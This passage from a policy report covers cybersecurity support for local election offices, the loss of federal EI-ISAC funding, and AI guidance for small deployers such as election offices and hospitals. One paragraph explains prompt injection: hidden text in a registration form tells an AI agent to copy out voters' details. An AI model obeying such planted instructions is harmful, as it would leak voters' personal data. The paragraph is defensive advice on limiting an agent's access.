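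The two programs became more alike over time. Ohio set aside $3.2 million of its 2020 money for cybersecurity experts to assist the counties, according to the Secretary of State's *HAVA Grant Funds Updated Program Narrative*. By 2023 it had "cyber liaisons" in four regions, who did much the same job as the Illinois navigators. Ohio had thus added visiting experts to its original order, and Illinois, which began with visiting experts, had attached a condition to its grants. Neither state seems to have thought its first method was enough.

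Both states introduced help, money and obligation together, so the results can't show which mattered most. Ohio's boards may have complied because LaRose ordered them to, or they might have done the same work for $50,000 and a daily phone call. Illinois could have compared offices with and without navigators by sending them to two zones a year before the other two, but it staffed all four in the same period. Comparing the two states doesn't help much either, because Ohio's boards all serve whole counties, while Illinois's authorities include six city boards.

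Nearly all of the results also come from the people who ran the programs. The Illinois figures appear in an award application and in reports to the funding agency. Ohio's come from an elected official who often described his state as a national leader in election security. Comparing the states shows that some of the claims are wrong. The Galion Inquirer repeated the claim that Ohio was the only state to offer the latest federal grants directly to local election officials, but Illinois had been doing so since its program's first year.

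The counts are still useful for things an office either has or lacks, such as a network sensor or a membership. Claims about attacks prevented deserve much less weight.

The Brennan Center estimated that extending navigators to the whole country would cost $830 million over five years, as Hancock (2019) reported in *Illinois*. That is $166 million a year, or about $16,000 for each election jurisdiction. The yearly cost is more than three times what Congress provided for all election security grants in 2026. The cost per jurisdiction could be lower if one navigator served several towns that share a county's computer staff.

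### Orders without enough money

The main objection to directives is that they can add work without adding capacity. A county board that can't afford a technician may respond to an order by neglecting other work, as Mahoning County's director did for a summer, or by ticking boxes on a checklist without doing the work properly.

Ohio's later orders partly support this objection. The first came with $50,000 per county and a pool of unspent funds. In May 2025, LaRose warned boards that they could no longer count on federal money, according to StateScoop's *Ohio secretary of state pushes new security directive for county election boards*. He asked the governor and legislature for $10,000 per county, but the boards had to carry out the cybersecurity measures by August 29 whether or not they received it.

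Even with the $10,000, a board could hire a contractor for only about two hours a week for a year, assuming a rate of $100 an hour. In that time the contractor would have to run a weekly scan, fix serious flaws within 15 days, complete a monthly checklist and prepare for an audit. A county with its own IT department could take on this work, but a board without one would find it hardest to fix every flaw on schedule, because a scan may find one flaw or fifty.

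However, most of Ohio's help is separate from the cash grants. The state still supplies monitoring software, regional specialists and auditors who help to fix the problems they find. NBC4 reported that the 2020 order came with extra help for counties with and without full-time cybersecurity staff. A small board may therefore need fewer hours to comply than the list of requirements suggests. Ohio's experience supports combining orders with services, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if the services stopped.

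The state does not control some of those services. The 2025 order required boards to use the federal scanning service and keep their contact details current with MS-ISAC, which had recently lost much of its federal funding. Ohio's network sensors and its tool for blocking malicious websites also came through MS-ISAC. If these services closed, boards would be unable to follow the order unless the state paid for replacements.

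### What happens with advice alone?

The best comparison would be a state that offered advice without money or obligation. Illinois came close for a short time in 2018, when it was encouraging its local offices to join the two information-sharing centers but hadn't yet begun signing them up for the navigator program.

In September 2018 NBC News reported that only about a quarter of the state's voting districts had signed on to the program. The state board corrected this, as *Just 25 percent of local election commissions have fully signed on* (Miller, 2018) explained. Sandvoss had been answering a question about MS-ISAC on August 1, before the program was open to anyone, so the figure measures how many offices had responded to encouragement.

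By July 29, 2019, all 108 Illinois offices belonged to EI-ISAC, and membership was now a condition of getting a grant. Over roughly the same period, the number of local and territorial offices that EI-ISAC served nationwide grew by about a third, from more than 1,500 to more than 2,000, or perhaps 20 percent of all election offices. Membership in Illinois grew far more, so the national trend can't explain most of the state's increase.

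The comparison is rough because the two Illinois figures are for different centers. EI-ISAC was only a few months old in August 2018, and some offices may have joined it without joining MS-ISAC. More offices would probably have joined after another year of state encouragement, even without a grant. Some had also heard that grants would depend on taking part when the first figure was recorded, so that figure may not reflect the effect of advice alone.

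Registration is also about the easiest thing a state can ask for, since an office only has to fill in a form to begin receiving alerts. The rise from a quarter to 100 percent suggests that a modest grant with conditions can get nearly every office to take a small step, including offices that ignored the same advice when it came without a grant. Registration figures don't show whether the clerks went on to read the alerts.

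## What did the election information-sharing center add, and what followed the loss of federal funds?

A clerk could join EI-ISAC by filling in a form, but the benefit depended on what the office did after joining. The Center for Internet Security ran EI-ISAC with money from CISA, and CISA officials told GAO that EI-ISAC was the main channel for exchanging information about threats to elections. Membership was free until 2025. Members received warnings by email and could ask for tools that monitored or protected their networks.

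### How a warning traveled

A warning often began when one office noticed something odd, such as repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar internet address. The office could report it to the Center for Internet Security's 24-hour operations center. Reporting was voluntary, according to the organization's *EI-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Analysts then shared the address with other members, whose technicians could block it before the attacker reached them.

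Other warnings began with Albert sensors, which monitor network traffic for signs of known threats. Staff at the operations center discarded false alarms and passed on the real threats. Sixteen of the 23 states that answered a survey for the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report* used these sensors.

On election days the exchange was faster. EI-ISAC held a situation room, much like a large video call, on a platform that the Department of Homeland Security supplied. In 2024 Maine's election cybersecurity director received warnings about harmful websites in time to block them, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?*

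Federal staff also contributed warnings. During the 2024 election cycle, someone mailed suspicious packages of white powder to election offices in more than a dozen states. O'Neill reported in *U.S. elections face security test as DHS cuts local cyber support* that CISA sent officials photographs of the envelopes and handwriting. A clerk with no technical training could use that warning, but blocking an internet address takes someone who can change network settings.

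### Alerts that need a reader and tools that run by themselves

The table sorts EI-ISAC's main services by the work they left for the office.

| Service | Set-up | Work after that | If nobody in the office pays attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, advisories and newsletters | Register an email address | Read them, decide what applies and act | Nothing changes |
| Checks of the office's public internet addresses | List the addresses | Update or close whatever the check finds | The weakness stays open |
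| Albert sensor | Install it on the network | Respond when the operations center calls | Analysts may spot a break-in that the office doesn't stop |
| Blocking of malicious web addresses | Change a network setting | Almost none | The blocking continues |
| Protective software on each computer | Install it | Follow up on serious cases | The software still blocks known threats |

The written warnings were often sensible but general. EI-ISAC's *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024) told members that spam and phishing were what they reported most often, and that ordinary malicious emails could compromise a network even when nobody was targeting elections. A clerk who read this might be more careful with attachments, but a temporary worker who hadn't read it could still open one.

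The blocking service works without that care. Before a computer opens a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in an online directory. The service checks each lookup against a list of harmful sites and refuses any that match, so a worker who clicks on a bad link sees an error page. The clerk in the earlier example had only 16 hours a year for security, which is enough time to make one settings change but not to handle a weekly stream of alerts.

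Albert sensors are somewhere in between. They detect threats but don't block them, and they monitor only the network where the office has installed them. If a town's email runs on another network, the sensor doesn't cover it. These services covered offices' everyday administrative networks, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Tools & Resources*, and none of them touched the machines that record or count votes.

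### Does membership show that offices used the services?

EI-ISAC had 1,384 local election offices as members in 2018 and 2,267 by November 2019, its director told GAO. Its share of the 10,300 local jurisdictions rose from about 13 percent to 22 percent. All 50 states were also members. By late 2019, about 14 times as many local offices had joined EI-ISAC as had signed up for CISA's scanning.

Part of the difference is that joining required so little, and part may be pressure from states such as Illinois, though its 108 offices can account for at most 12 percent of the increase. Ohio made membership mandatory in 2022, so later totals would be an even weaker measure of what clerks wanted. A comparable count of local election offices from just before the 2025 cuts is hard to find. The larger MS-ISAC, which served every kind of state and local body, had roughly 19,000 members in 2025, according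 to StateScoop.

Membership alone shows only that an office had a registered contact. Officials from all eight states that GAO interviewed spoke well of the information they got from EI-ISAC, but state offices are much more likely than town clerks to have someone who can act on it. Government Technology reported that 78 percent of respondents to a NACo survey of its members used MS-ISAC services in some way, which could mean reading one email a month. Counties that answer a cybersecurity survey also probably pay more attention to the subject than those that don't.

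The figures for Election Day 2024 come closer to measuring use. About 1,300 people took part in the situation room, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024). Even if each had come from a different local office, they would have represented only 13 percent of jurisdictions, and state officials also took part. Members sent roughly 50 reports that day. More than half concerned scanning or attempts to guess passwords, and members could use the reports to block the addresses involved.

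Fifty reports from 1,300 people could mean that most participants only listened, or that they had little to report. The Center for Internet Security's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024) suggests that the day was fairly quiet. Many scanning reports described routine activity with no sign that anyone was targeting elections, and no member reported a successful break-in. Threats of violence made up 14 percent of reports, up from 2 percent in 2020, because of a wave of emailed bomb threats.

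On the same day the blocking service stopped 138,782 attempts to connect to harmful addresses. Nearly 60,000 of these were to known malware sites, and nearly 30,000 were to servers that attackers use to control infected computers. The attempts can't be counted as separate attacks, because one infected machine can try the same address thousands of times. The Center for Internet Security didn't publish how many election offices the total covers. Still, the total shows that the service was working in offices where staff were busy with voters, and there is no equivalent figure for alerts that anyone read and acted on.

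### How the federal support ended

In February 2025 CISA began a review of its election work and put more than a dozen election staff on leave. In a March 3 letter, it told the Center for Internet Security that EI-ISAC's work "no longer supports Department priorities." On March 11 the agency also announced a large cut to MS-ISAC. Together the two centers lost about $10 million a year, and the Center for Internet Security posted a notice that it no longer supported EI-ISAC.

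The larger center, MS-ISAC, had been serving more than 17,000 public bodies when the cut removed just under half of its funding, according to Dowdall, Mellerio and colleagues in *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) loses federal funding*. It continued to operate but began charging for membership on June 23, and its remaining federal support ended on September 30, 2025. A smaller EI-ISAC continued as part of the paid membership.

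The November 2025 elections were the first without the national situation room. EI-ISAC tried to set up its own but couldn't afford the software licenses. It sent members a report every two hours instead, and officials could no longer discuss a threat with one another as it developed. "We have lost the ability to communicate on a national scale," said Paul Lux, who chairs EI-ISAC and runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida. The federal government still shared its own threat information with the Center for Internet Security.

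In April 2026 Congress tried to reverse part of the cut by instructing CISA, in the statement accompanying the department's budget, to continue EI-ISAC and keep an election security adviser in each region. Such statements usually guide agencies but aren't part of the law. By September 2 CISA had given EI-ISAC none of the more than $39.6 million appropriated, according to a letter from two senior Democrats that Senator Padilla's office (2026) published.

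In 2024, CISA set up a war room for Election Day and briefed reporters every few hours. The New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent" from the 2026 midterms, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### The administration's reasons

CISA said that ending the payments would help it focus on "mission critical areas, and eliminate redundancies," Newsday reported in March 2025. There was some duplication, since CISA offered its own vulnerability scanning and EI-ISAC also checked members' public internet addresses. But the situation room, at least, wasn't redundant, because no one was ready to take it over.

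The other reason was political. Trump and many Republicans in Congress argued that CISA's work on election misinformation was federal overreach and violated the First Amendment. A Homeland Security spokesperson told NOTUS that the agency's budget under President Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering." Former CISA leaders denied censoring anyone and said the agency had only helped states notify social media companies about false posts.

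Whoever is right about that, the complaint concerns speech, so it isn't a reason to stop paying for network sensors or a blocking service. Bridget Bean, CISA's acting director in early 2025, told employees that the aim was to confine election work to the agency's "cyber and physical security mission," which covers most of what EI-ISAC did.

### Did the services remain in place?

CISA has said throughout that its help is still available. Its election security plan, released 40 days before the 2026 midterms, states that the department "consistently supported" the delivery of free services to election officials who ask for them. But several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that live tabletop exercises and penetration tests, which CISA used to provide, weren't available that year (Swenson, 2026, *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*).

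State officials from both parties complained. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told NOTUS that his state had received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. Minnesota's Steve Simon, a Democrat, expected to spend about $250,000 on private penetration tests. He said the state could replace nearly everything except the intelligence briefings, which nobody sells.

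Some states were less affected. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said CISA had continued its free reviews of the state's public websites, according to ABC News. His office had also hired a departing CISA election adviser. Missouri's Denny Hoskins, also a Republican, said he wasn't worried about the loss of support. These accounts fit the earlier pattern, in which automated scans continued but services that need staff became scarce. However, former CISA officials told O'Neill that the quality of the scans had declined.

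David Becker, who directs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, concluded that "no state, red or blue, is relying upon the federal government" for this help. That is a little too sweeping, since DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that West Virginia was still using the website reviews and Arizona planned to accept federal help on Election Day.

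Arizona's case also shows why restoring the budget might not be enough. In June 2025, hackers broke into the state's online candidate portal and replaced candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes called in state officials but delayed telling CISA because, as Norden recounts, his office had lost confidence in the agency's good faith. A warning system can't alert others to an attack that the victim doesn't report, so distrust in one state can leave offices in other states less informed.

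### Two neighboring counties

*Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (Karnowski and Smyth, 2025) includes accounts from Los Angeles and Orange counties, which both held California's special election in November 2025. The Los Angeles registrar's office said it still got threat intelligence, network monitoring and security testing from CISA, but that local offices now had to pay for some services that federal money used to cover. Orange County Registrar Bob Page said state offices and other county departments had "stepped up" to "fill the void left by CISA's absence."

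The two counties may have depended on different services, though neither registrar's statement settles this. Los Angeles named mostly technical ones, while CISA had told California in September that it was leaving a task force of federal, state and local agencies that supported county election offices. Both counties have millions of residents and large departments to call on, so neither represents a county where the clerk also handles IT.

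### What local officials said in the surveys

The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) drew responses from a much wider group of 858 local officials between mid-April and mid-May, a few weeks after the first cuts. Sixty-one percent were concerned about cuts to CISA's services, and 87 percent thought it important for state and local governments to make up the loss.

In a Brennan Center survey of 834 officials in early 2026, 75 percent said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to address the cuts. Norden, who runs the center's elections program, said only 6 percent reported that state and local help had fully made up for what they lost. Forty-five percent were satisfied with federal support, down from 52 percent in 2024.

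The 75 percent figure is easy to overread because the surveys don't show how many offices lost a service they had been using. An office that never used a federal service had nothing to replace, and in the center's 2023 survey only about 6 percent of officials worked in an office that had received CISA's scanning. Two years later, about ten times that share were worried about the cuts. Some of them would have used other services, and some were probably worried about losing help they might need one day.

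Roughly one in ten invited officials answered each survey. The researchers weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, which corrects for having too few small offices in the sample. But the small offices that replied may have been the ones with time to spare, and weighting doesn't correct for that.

### Who paid for membership?

The $10 million that CISA withdrew came to about $590 a year for each of the 17,000 members. Lux said many "cyber underserved" offices would find it "nearly impossible" to add a larger sum, $1,000, to their budgets. Small offices struggle with bills of this size partly because someone has to request the money, justify it and wait for the next budget. More than one in five officials in the 2026 Brennan Center survey had recently had a budget request denied.

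States could pay for everyone, but the new fees came after many states had set their budgets. States also couldn't pay the fees with money from the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, according to StateTech (2026). The available counts of paying members cover different groups.

| Date | Group | Members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Local election offices in EI-ISAC (free) | 2,267 |
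| 2025 | All public bodies in MS-ISAC (mostly before fees) | Roughly 19,000 |
| December 2025 | Election offices signed up for membership | 500 |
| February 2026 | States and territories paying, or about to pay, for all their public bodies | 16 |
| February 2026 | States paying for state agencies only | 8 |
| February 2026 | Single organizations | About 3,000 |

The February figures come from Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In late April, Norden counted only "at least 13" states with statewide membership, so some of the 16 were slow to finish. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reported that membership had fallen by more than half.

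Five hundred election offices is about a fifth of the 2019 total and 5 percent of all local jurisdictions. The loss was probably smaller, because Lux's figure may leave out offices that their states cover. California, New York and Texas, with its 254 counties, were all on the February list. But statewide membership only makes an office eligible, so a Texas clerk who doesn't know about it or hasn't installed anything benefits no more than before.

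The Center for Internet Security kept serving offices that didn't pay. Its president, John Gilligan, told Governing in late 2025, "We have not turned anything off," though he expected to eventually reduce services for those with no plans to join. So for a while, an office could let its membership lapse and still have malicious addresses blocked.

Statewide membership purchases help small places most. Vermont bought membership for its towns, schools and utilities, many of which have no IT staff, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *State expands cybersecurity support with secured access to resource hub*. In Washington State, where EI-ISAC had classed 15 of the 39 counties as underserved, the counties joined MS-ISAC in September 2025 and the secretary of state's office agreed to lease newer Albert sensors, Shoreline Area News (2025) reported.

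This shifts the risk of a cut from the federal government to the states. Government Technology reported that Kansas bought coverage for its counties, cities and school districts only through September 2026, a month before the midterms. Under the MS-ISAC member agreement (2026), a town covered by its state stays in good standing only if the state has paid the fee, so the town can lose its membership even if it follows every rule.

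Fees also reduce what the paying members get. When an office leaves, the center loses its reports and perhaps a sensor, so the remaining offices see fewer early signs of an attack. Subscriptions therefore suit an information-sharing center less well than they suit a software product, and a similar center for AI would have the same problem.

### After the 2026 midterms

Election Day 2026 seems to have been fairly calm, with an election security center reporting limited threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). A bomb threat briefly forced voters outdoors at an Ohio polling place, and equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims of interference. One calm day can't show that the cuts did no harm, because serious attacks were already rare. With fewer offices reporting to one another, fewer people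 would notice a minor attack.

As of early December, no one seems to have published a count of the offices that paid for membership, switched to state services or went without. The Brennan Center's survey from the start of the year is still the best guide, and it suggests that most offices got nothing extra.

Those offices still have some help. Former CISA election specialists helped start the Election Security Exchange, which sends officials free threat analysis and plain-language advice. States United's *Sharing the Facts About the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* describes how states have also used their National Guard and private contractors. But an office that can't pay for membership and gets nothing from its state is left mostly with free written advice.

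## What AI safety guidance reaches small deployers, and do they use it?

Most help with AI also comes as free written advice. Election officials increasingly want it, according to three surveys by the Brennan Center.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local election officials who answered | 735 | 858 | 834 |
| Use AI in their work | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Want government guidance on using AI | 31% | 40% | 46% |

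In 2026 almost three times as many election officials wanted guidance as used AI, so at least 30 percent of all officials wanted advice about tools they didn't report using. Only 19 percent said they didn't want any guidance, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). AI vendors had approached 15 percent of officials by the Brennan Center's 2025 survey and 19 percent by the next one, so some clerks may first learn about AI from a sales pitch.

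The 16 percent is probably an undercount. Microsoft Office and Google Workspace have quietly added AI features, according to *Learning Curve*, a newsletter from Arizona State University's AI & Elections Clinic, and an official who uses them may not think of that as using AI. An official may also not know that a colleague uses a chatbot. The figures combine offices of all sizes, so they don't show whether the smallest ones use AI less or want guidance more.

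### What offices do with AI, and what can go wrong

Officials mostly use AI for routine work, such as drafting social media posts and press releases and making graphics. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026), a guide based on the experience of election offices, describes how offices used AI to plan a year of social media posts, assign poll workers to shifts, forecast turnout, transcribe meetings and turn manuals into training for particular jobs.

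The EAC picked offices that had used AI successfully, but several still ran into errors. Draft posts contained the wrong election terms. One meeting transcript included inappropriate words that nobody had spoken. The transcription tools got technical terms wrong and confused speakers with similar voices. The first poll worker schedule needed reworking, and the office learned to specify which conditions were requirements, such as the skills each polling place needs, and which were preferences.

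The turnout forecast is the best example of checking. The office collected early voting figures from five past primaries, asked the AI to predict turnout on days whose results the office already knew, and adjusted the model to match the actual figures. It then used the model to forecast turnout partway through a new primary. Nobody can check a forecast in advance, but this method catches a model that would have failed in past primaries.

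Some harms can happen even when the AI makes no mistake. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, Lia Merivaki, a researcher at Georgetown University, describes an office that uses AI to find voters whose records are missing information, then writes to them to verify that they are citizens. According to Merivaki, this violates federal law and could make eligible voters feel intimidated. A clerk who checked the list for errors wouldn't notice the problem, because the list could be accurate.

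Other risks come from attackers. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), written with Arizona State University and The Elections Group, a consulting firm, warns about products that use AI agents to process paperwork. Agents can take actions, such as changing a record, as well as answer questions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could send in a registration form with hidden text telling the AI to copy out voters' details. The agent may mistake the text for an instruction from the office, and can carry it out if it has access to the voter database. An office can reduce the danger by limiting the agent's access, but this requires someone who understands the product's settings.

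Clerks can do nothing about some flaws in AI tools, even if they follow every item on a safety checklist. In 2025, for example, Microsoft fixed one in its AI assistant, Copilot, that could have let a hacker take sensitive data from an account just by sending the owner an email. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it before the fix.

Voters also ask chatbots about elections, whether or not their local election office uses AI. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, told ABC News for *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that a voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state could get the rules for a different one, since seven other states also have a Harrison County. But accuracy has improved quickly. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that in late 2025, 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers to voting questions and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained errors.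 By early 2026, the testers found no verifiable factual errors from either, although the answers were still incomplete and didn't consistently send voters to official sites.

Better accuracy makes AI safer, but it may also make the most common safety advice, to have a person check everything, less effective. A checker who finds an error in one of every 12 answers soon sees why the job matters, but someone who has read 200 correct drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, even though a proper check takes just as long. Better accuracy also doesn't prevent prompt injection or an unlawful letter to voters.

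### What the guidance asks of a clerk

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) published its first AI toolkit for election officials in 2023. In the newsletter announcing it, the agency described the impact of AI as "yet to be seen." The *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, a later bill in Congress archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, would have given the EAC 60 days to issue voluntary guidelines on the risks and benefits of AI in elections. The bill did not become law, but the EAC still published its case studies in March 2026.

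A clerk could read the new eight-page guide in less than an hour. Its checklist has five steps: find tedious tasks, start with a low-risk one, write a simple policy, train the staff, and keep records to share with other offices. The policy should require a person to review everything the AI produces, ban personal information from prompts, and require staff to document their use of AI. Someone should also approve material before the office publishes it, and managers should regularly review the AI's output.

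This advice is far shorter than the security frameworks, but parts of it are still written for larger offices. Most offices in the smallest jurisdictions have no more than one full-time employee. A clerk who works alone has no colleague in the office to approve a post and no manager there to review the prompts. The clerk could ask someone at the county or in a neighboring town, but the guide doesn't help with arranging that.

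Two pieces of the advice are also hard to combine. In the scheduling example, staff gave the AI a spreadsheet of poll workers' skills, preferences and limits, which could include who doesn't get along with whom. Elsewhere the EAC tells offices never to put personally identifiable information into AI. To follow both, an office would first have to replace the workers' names with codes and remove other identifying details, a step missing from the example. Larger offices probably have someone who would spot the conflict.

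The EAC also advises offices to use paid workplace accounts for sensitive work. CivAI considers consumer tools generally not safe enough for election offices. It recommends corporate or government accounts, which tend to have stronger privacy terms, and warns that employees may use their own unsecured tools if the office doesn't provide a secure one. Government versions can also keep or delete records as state law requires and help staff answer public records requests, according to the AI & Elections Clinic's *Government-Specific AI Tools*.

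Buying such an account takes more work than reading a checklist, because someone has to compare products, find the money, and set the retention rules. Suppliers can speed this up with contracts that already contain the usual public-sector terms, but a town clerk may still need the county's approval. A clerk who can't get an account must either give up AI for sensitive work or ignore the advice.

The EAC wants offices to disclose AI use when they publish content or make significant decisions, and it supplies a sample sentence. But Merivaki says there is some evidence that voters distrust information produced with AI, particularly when they know about it. This doesn't justify hiding AI use, since voters who found out later might trust the office even less. But it gives clerks a reason to skip the disclosure, and nobody outside the office would easily notice.

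### Frameworks and templates

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary and works much like the agency's cybersecurity framework, with 72 subcategories under four functions. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI (the kind that produces text and images). The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST doesn't expect any one organization to take every action, so a small office would first have to work out which apply.

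In *Rise of the Machine*, a presentation for county officials, Crane and Moser (2025) translated the four functions into tasks for a local office. Matt Crane runs the Colorado County Clerks Association, and Mike Moser advises the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a nonprofit that trains election officials.

| Function | Purpose | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set rules and responsibilities | Form an AI workgroup, write a use policy and a code of conduct, consult the people affected |
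| Map | Find out how the office uses AI | List the uses, analyze their impact, document data sources, catalog the risks |
| Measure | Test the tools and watch for problems | Track performance, attack the system to find weaknesses, stress-test it, build in human feedback, get an outside assessment, log incidents |
| Manage | Give time and money to the risks | Write a plan for incidents, manage vendor risks, train staff, apply cybersecurity controls, keep improving |

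The presentation reduces 72 subcategories to 19 tasks, which helps, but the tasks still suit an office with several people. A clerk who uses a chatbot to draft notices can't form a workgroup, and has neither the skill nor the permission to test the chatbot by attacking it. The vendor or a state agency could run that test once for everyone. The tasks a clerk can do alone, such as listing the uses of AI and logging mistakes, are spread across the four functions.

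The City of San José hosts online templates from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share documents on managing AI. Crane and Moser recommend four of them: an AI policy, a governance handbook, a form for assessing an AI system's impact, and a plan for responding to incidents. They also recommend a use policy that Microsoft wrote for election officials. Someone in a small office could adapt one of these in an afternoon, but would have to learn the subject first to write a policy from scratch.

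An agency that uses a template still has to decide which tools its staff may use, who will approve new ones and who will check that people follow the rules. Agencies can download the documents without telling anyone, so even a count of downloads would mainly measure interest. A count of agencies with a finished policy would be better evidence, though it wouldn't show whether employees had read the policy.

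Van Buren County, Michigan, tried to connect its policy to what employees do. Happel (2025) explains in *From Hype to Policy* that when OpenAI released GPT-4, the county realized its staff would use AI with or without a plan. It formed a task force with someone from every department, and later a steering committee of commissioners and department heads. The county added AI rules to its existing rules on data security and personal information, used AI to help find gaps in the existing rules, and listed which tools employees may and may not use.

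Employees there must complete training and pass a test before they get unrestricted access to AI. This requirement is stronger than a policy alone because anyone who ignores the training doesn't get full access. It can't stop an employee from using a chatbot on a personal phone, and Happel gives no figures on how many people passed or how often anyone broke the rules. The task force also grew into a group that meets twice a month, which few town halls could manage.

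Ohio has built some of the safeguards into EVA, an AI assistant it developed to help election officials look up rules, according to NASS's *EVA* (2026), a presentation to the National Association of Secretaries of State. EVA uses only official election materials and has no access to the open internet. Officials must still verify its answers and take legal questions to a legal authority. Counties don't have to compare products or choose safe sources, since the state has already done so. But the state's safeguards don't cover a clerk who uses another chatbot to write a press release.

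### How many offices has the training reached?

Arizona State University's AI + Elections Clinic offers the most hands-on help, through full-day bootcamps that many participants presumably have to travel to attend. The second bootcamp, in December 2025, brought together more than 50 election officials and experts, according to *AI + Elections Bootcamps*, a page from the Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory, the university lab that runs the clinic. The bootcamps had already trained officials from more than 20 states, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's 2025 award entry, *Honorable Mention for Innovations or New Practices in Election Administration*.

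The lab held its fifth bootcamp in Atlanta in April 2026 (*Mechanics of Democracy Lab hosted its fifth AI + Elections Clinic Bootcamp*, 2026). The next month, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) described another that it had recently hosted for local officials. If each of the six bootcamps had trained 50 people, all from different offices, they would have reached 300 offices, about 3 percent of the national total. The real share is probably lower, because some participants weren't election officials and some may have come from the same office.

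The Atlanta session focused on how AI could help officials with their daily work. In Chicago, participants also studied fake audio and video and built trial versions of AI tools for their own offices. The Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory lists Microsoft, which sells AI products, as the clinic's sponsor. That commercial interest is relevant when judging whether the training makes offices safer, though the training may well help people avoid mistakes.

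The clinic also gives a one-hour talk on the basics and asks participants to rate three statements from 1 to 10 before and after it.

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident that I understand AI tools for election work | 4.81 | 6.98 |
| Understanding AI is relevant to my work | 6.10 | 7.44 |
| I have the tools and strategies to start using AI | 4.04 | 6.40 |

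These are large gains for an hour. But the clinic did not report how many people took part, and people often feel more confident right after a talk. The officials who came had also chosen to hear about AI, although a few wrote that they had no intention of using it. One office discourages using AI because of the water and energy it consumes.

Confidence is also a doubtful measure of safety. A clerk who feels ready to use AI may check its work better, or may hand it tasks that the EAC advises beginners to avoid, such as legal determinations. To tell these apart, the clinic could give participants a flawed draft before and after the talk and count the errors they find. It could also ask them three months later whether their office has written a policy.

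Pilot projects could provide better evidence than self-ratings, such as finished policies on AI use. In November 2025 the AI & Elections Clinic invited a few jurisdictions to try AI in poll worker training, and in May 2026 it invited offices to help develop such policies. Neither project seems to have published results yet.

Other advice is meant for everybody. Governing reported on a seven-step checklist for handling AI threats, which Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said went "to every single election official in the country." Reaching all of them is difficult. The center's own list for its 2026 survey had 8,760 officials, equivalent to about 85 percent of local jurisdictions, and fewer than one in ten of those officials responded. Opening a checklist takes less effort than answering a survey, so more officials may have read the checklist, but many probably didn't.

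Nearly all of this evidence is about awareness and sign-up. It shows that guidance exists, that officials want it and that at most a few hundred have taken a day of training. No study seems to have compared election offices of different sizes on how many have an AI policy or how many follow one. In 2025 Merivaki described AI policies in election administration as sparse, so many offices probably didn't have even a written policy.

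### Do small hospitals check their AI tools?

Hospitals have used AI for longer, and a national survey has asked them what they do to check it. The American Hospital Association runs the survey with federal funding. It covers generative AI and predictive AI, which estimates things such as whether a patient will get worse or miss an appointment.

Researchers urge hospitals to test predictive tools on their own patients, because a model can perform worse there than it did for its developer. One example is a model from Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63 on a common measure of accuracy in an outside test, far below its advertised performance. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, a model with that score would rate the first as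 higher risk about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Small hospitals use less AI than large ones. The table combines two analyses of the 2024 survey, both of which count only AI that works within a hospital's electronic records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for predictive AI, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) provides those for generative AI.

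| Type of hospital | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 27% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42% |
| Rural | 56% | 25% |
| Urban | 81% | 36% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 39% |

About half of the hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all of them. The survey ran from April to September 2024, so generative AI has surely spread since. Everson and colleagues expected half of hospitals to have it by the end of 2025.

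The more important safety comparison is among hospitals that use AI models, since a hospital without one has nothing to check. From the survey, Chang and colleagues found that 71 percent of these hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy with data from their own hospital or system in 2024, up from 63 percent the year before. The share that had done so for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent. In 2024, 58 percent monitored all or most of their models after testing.

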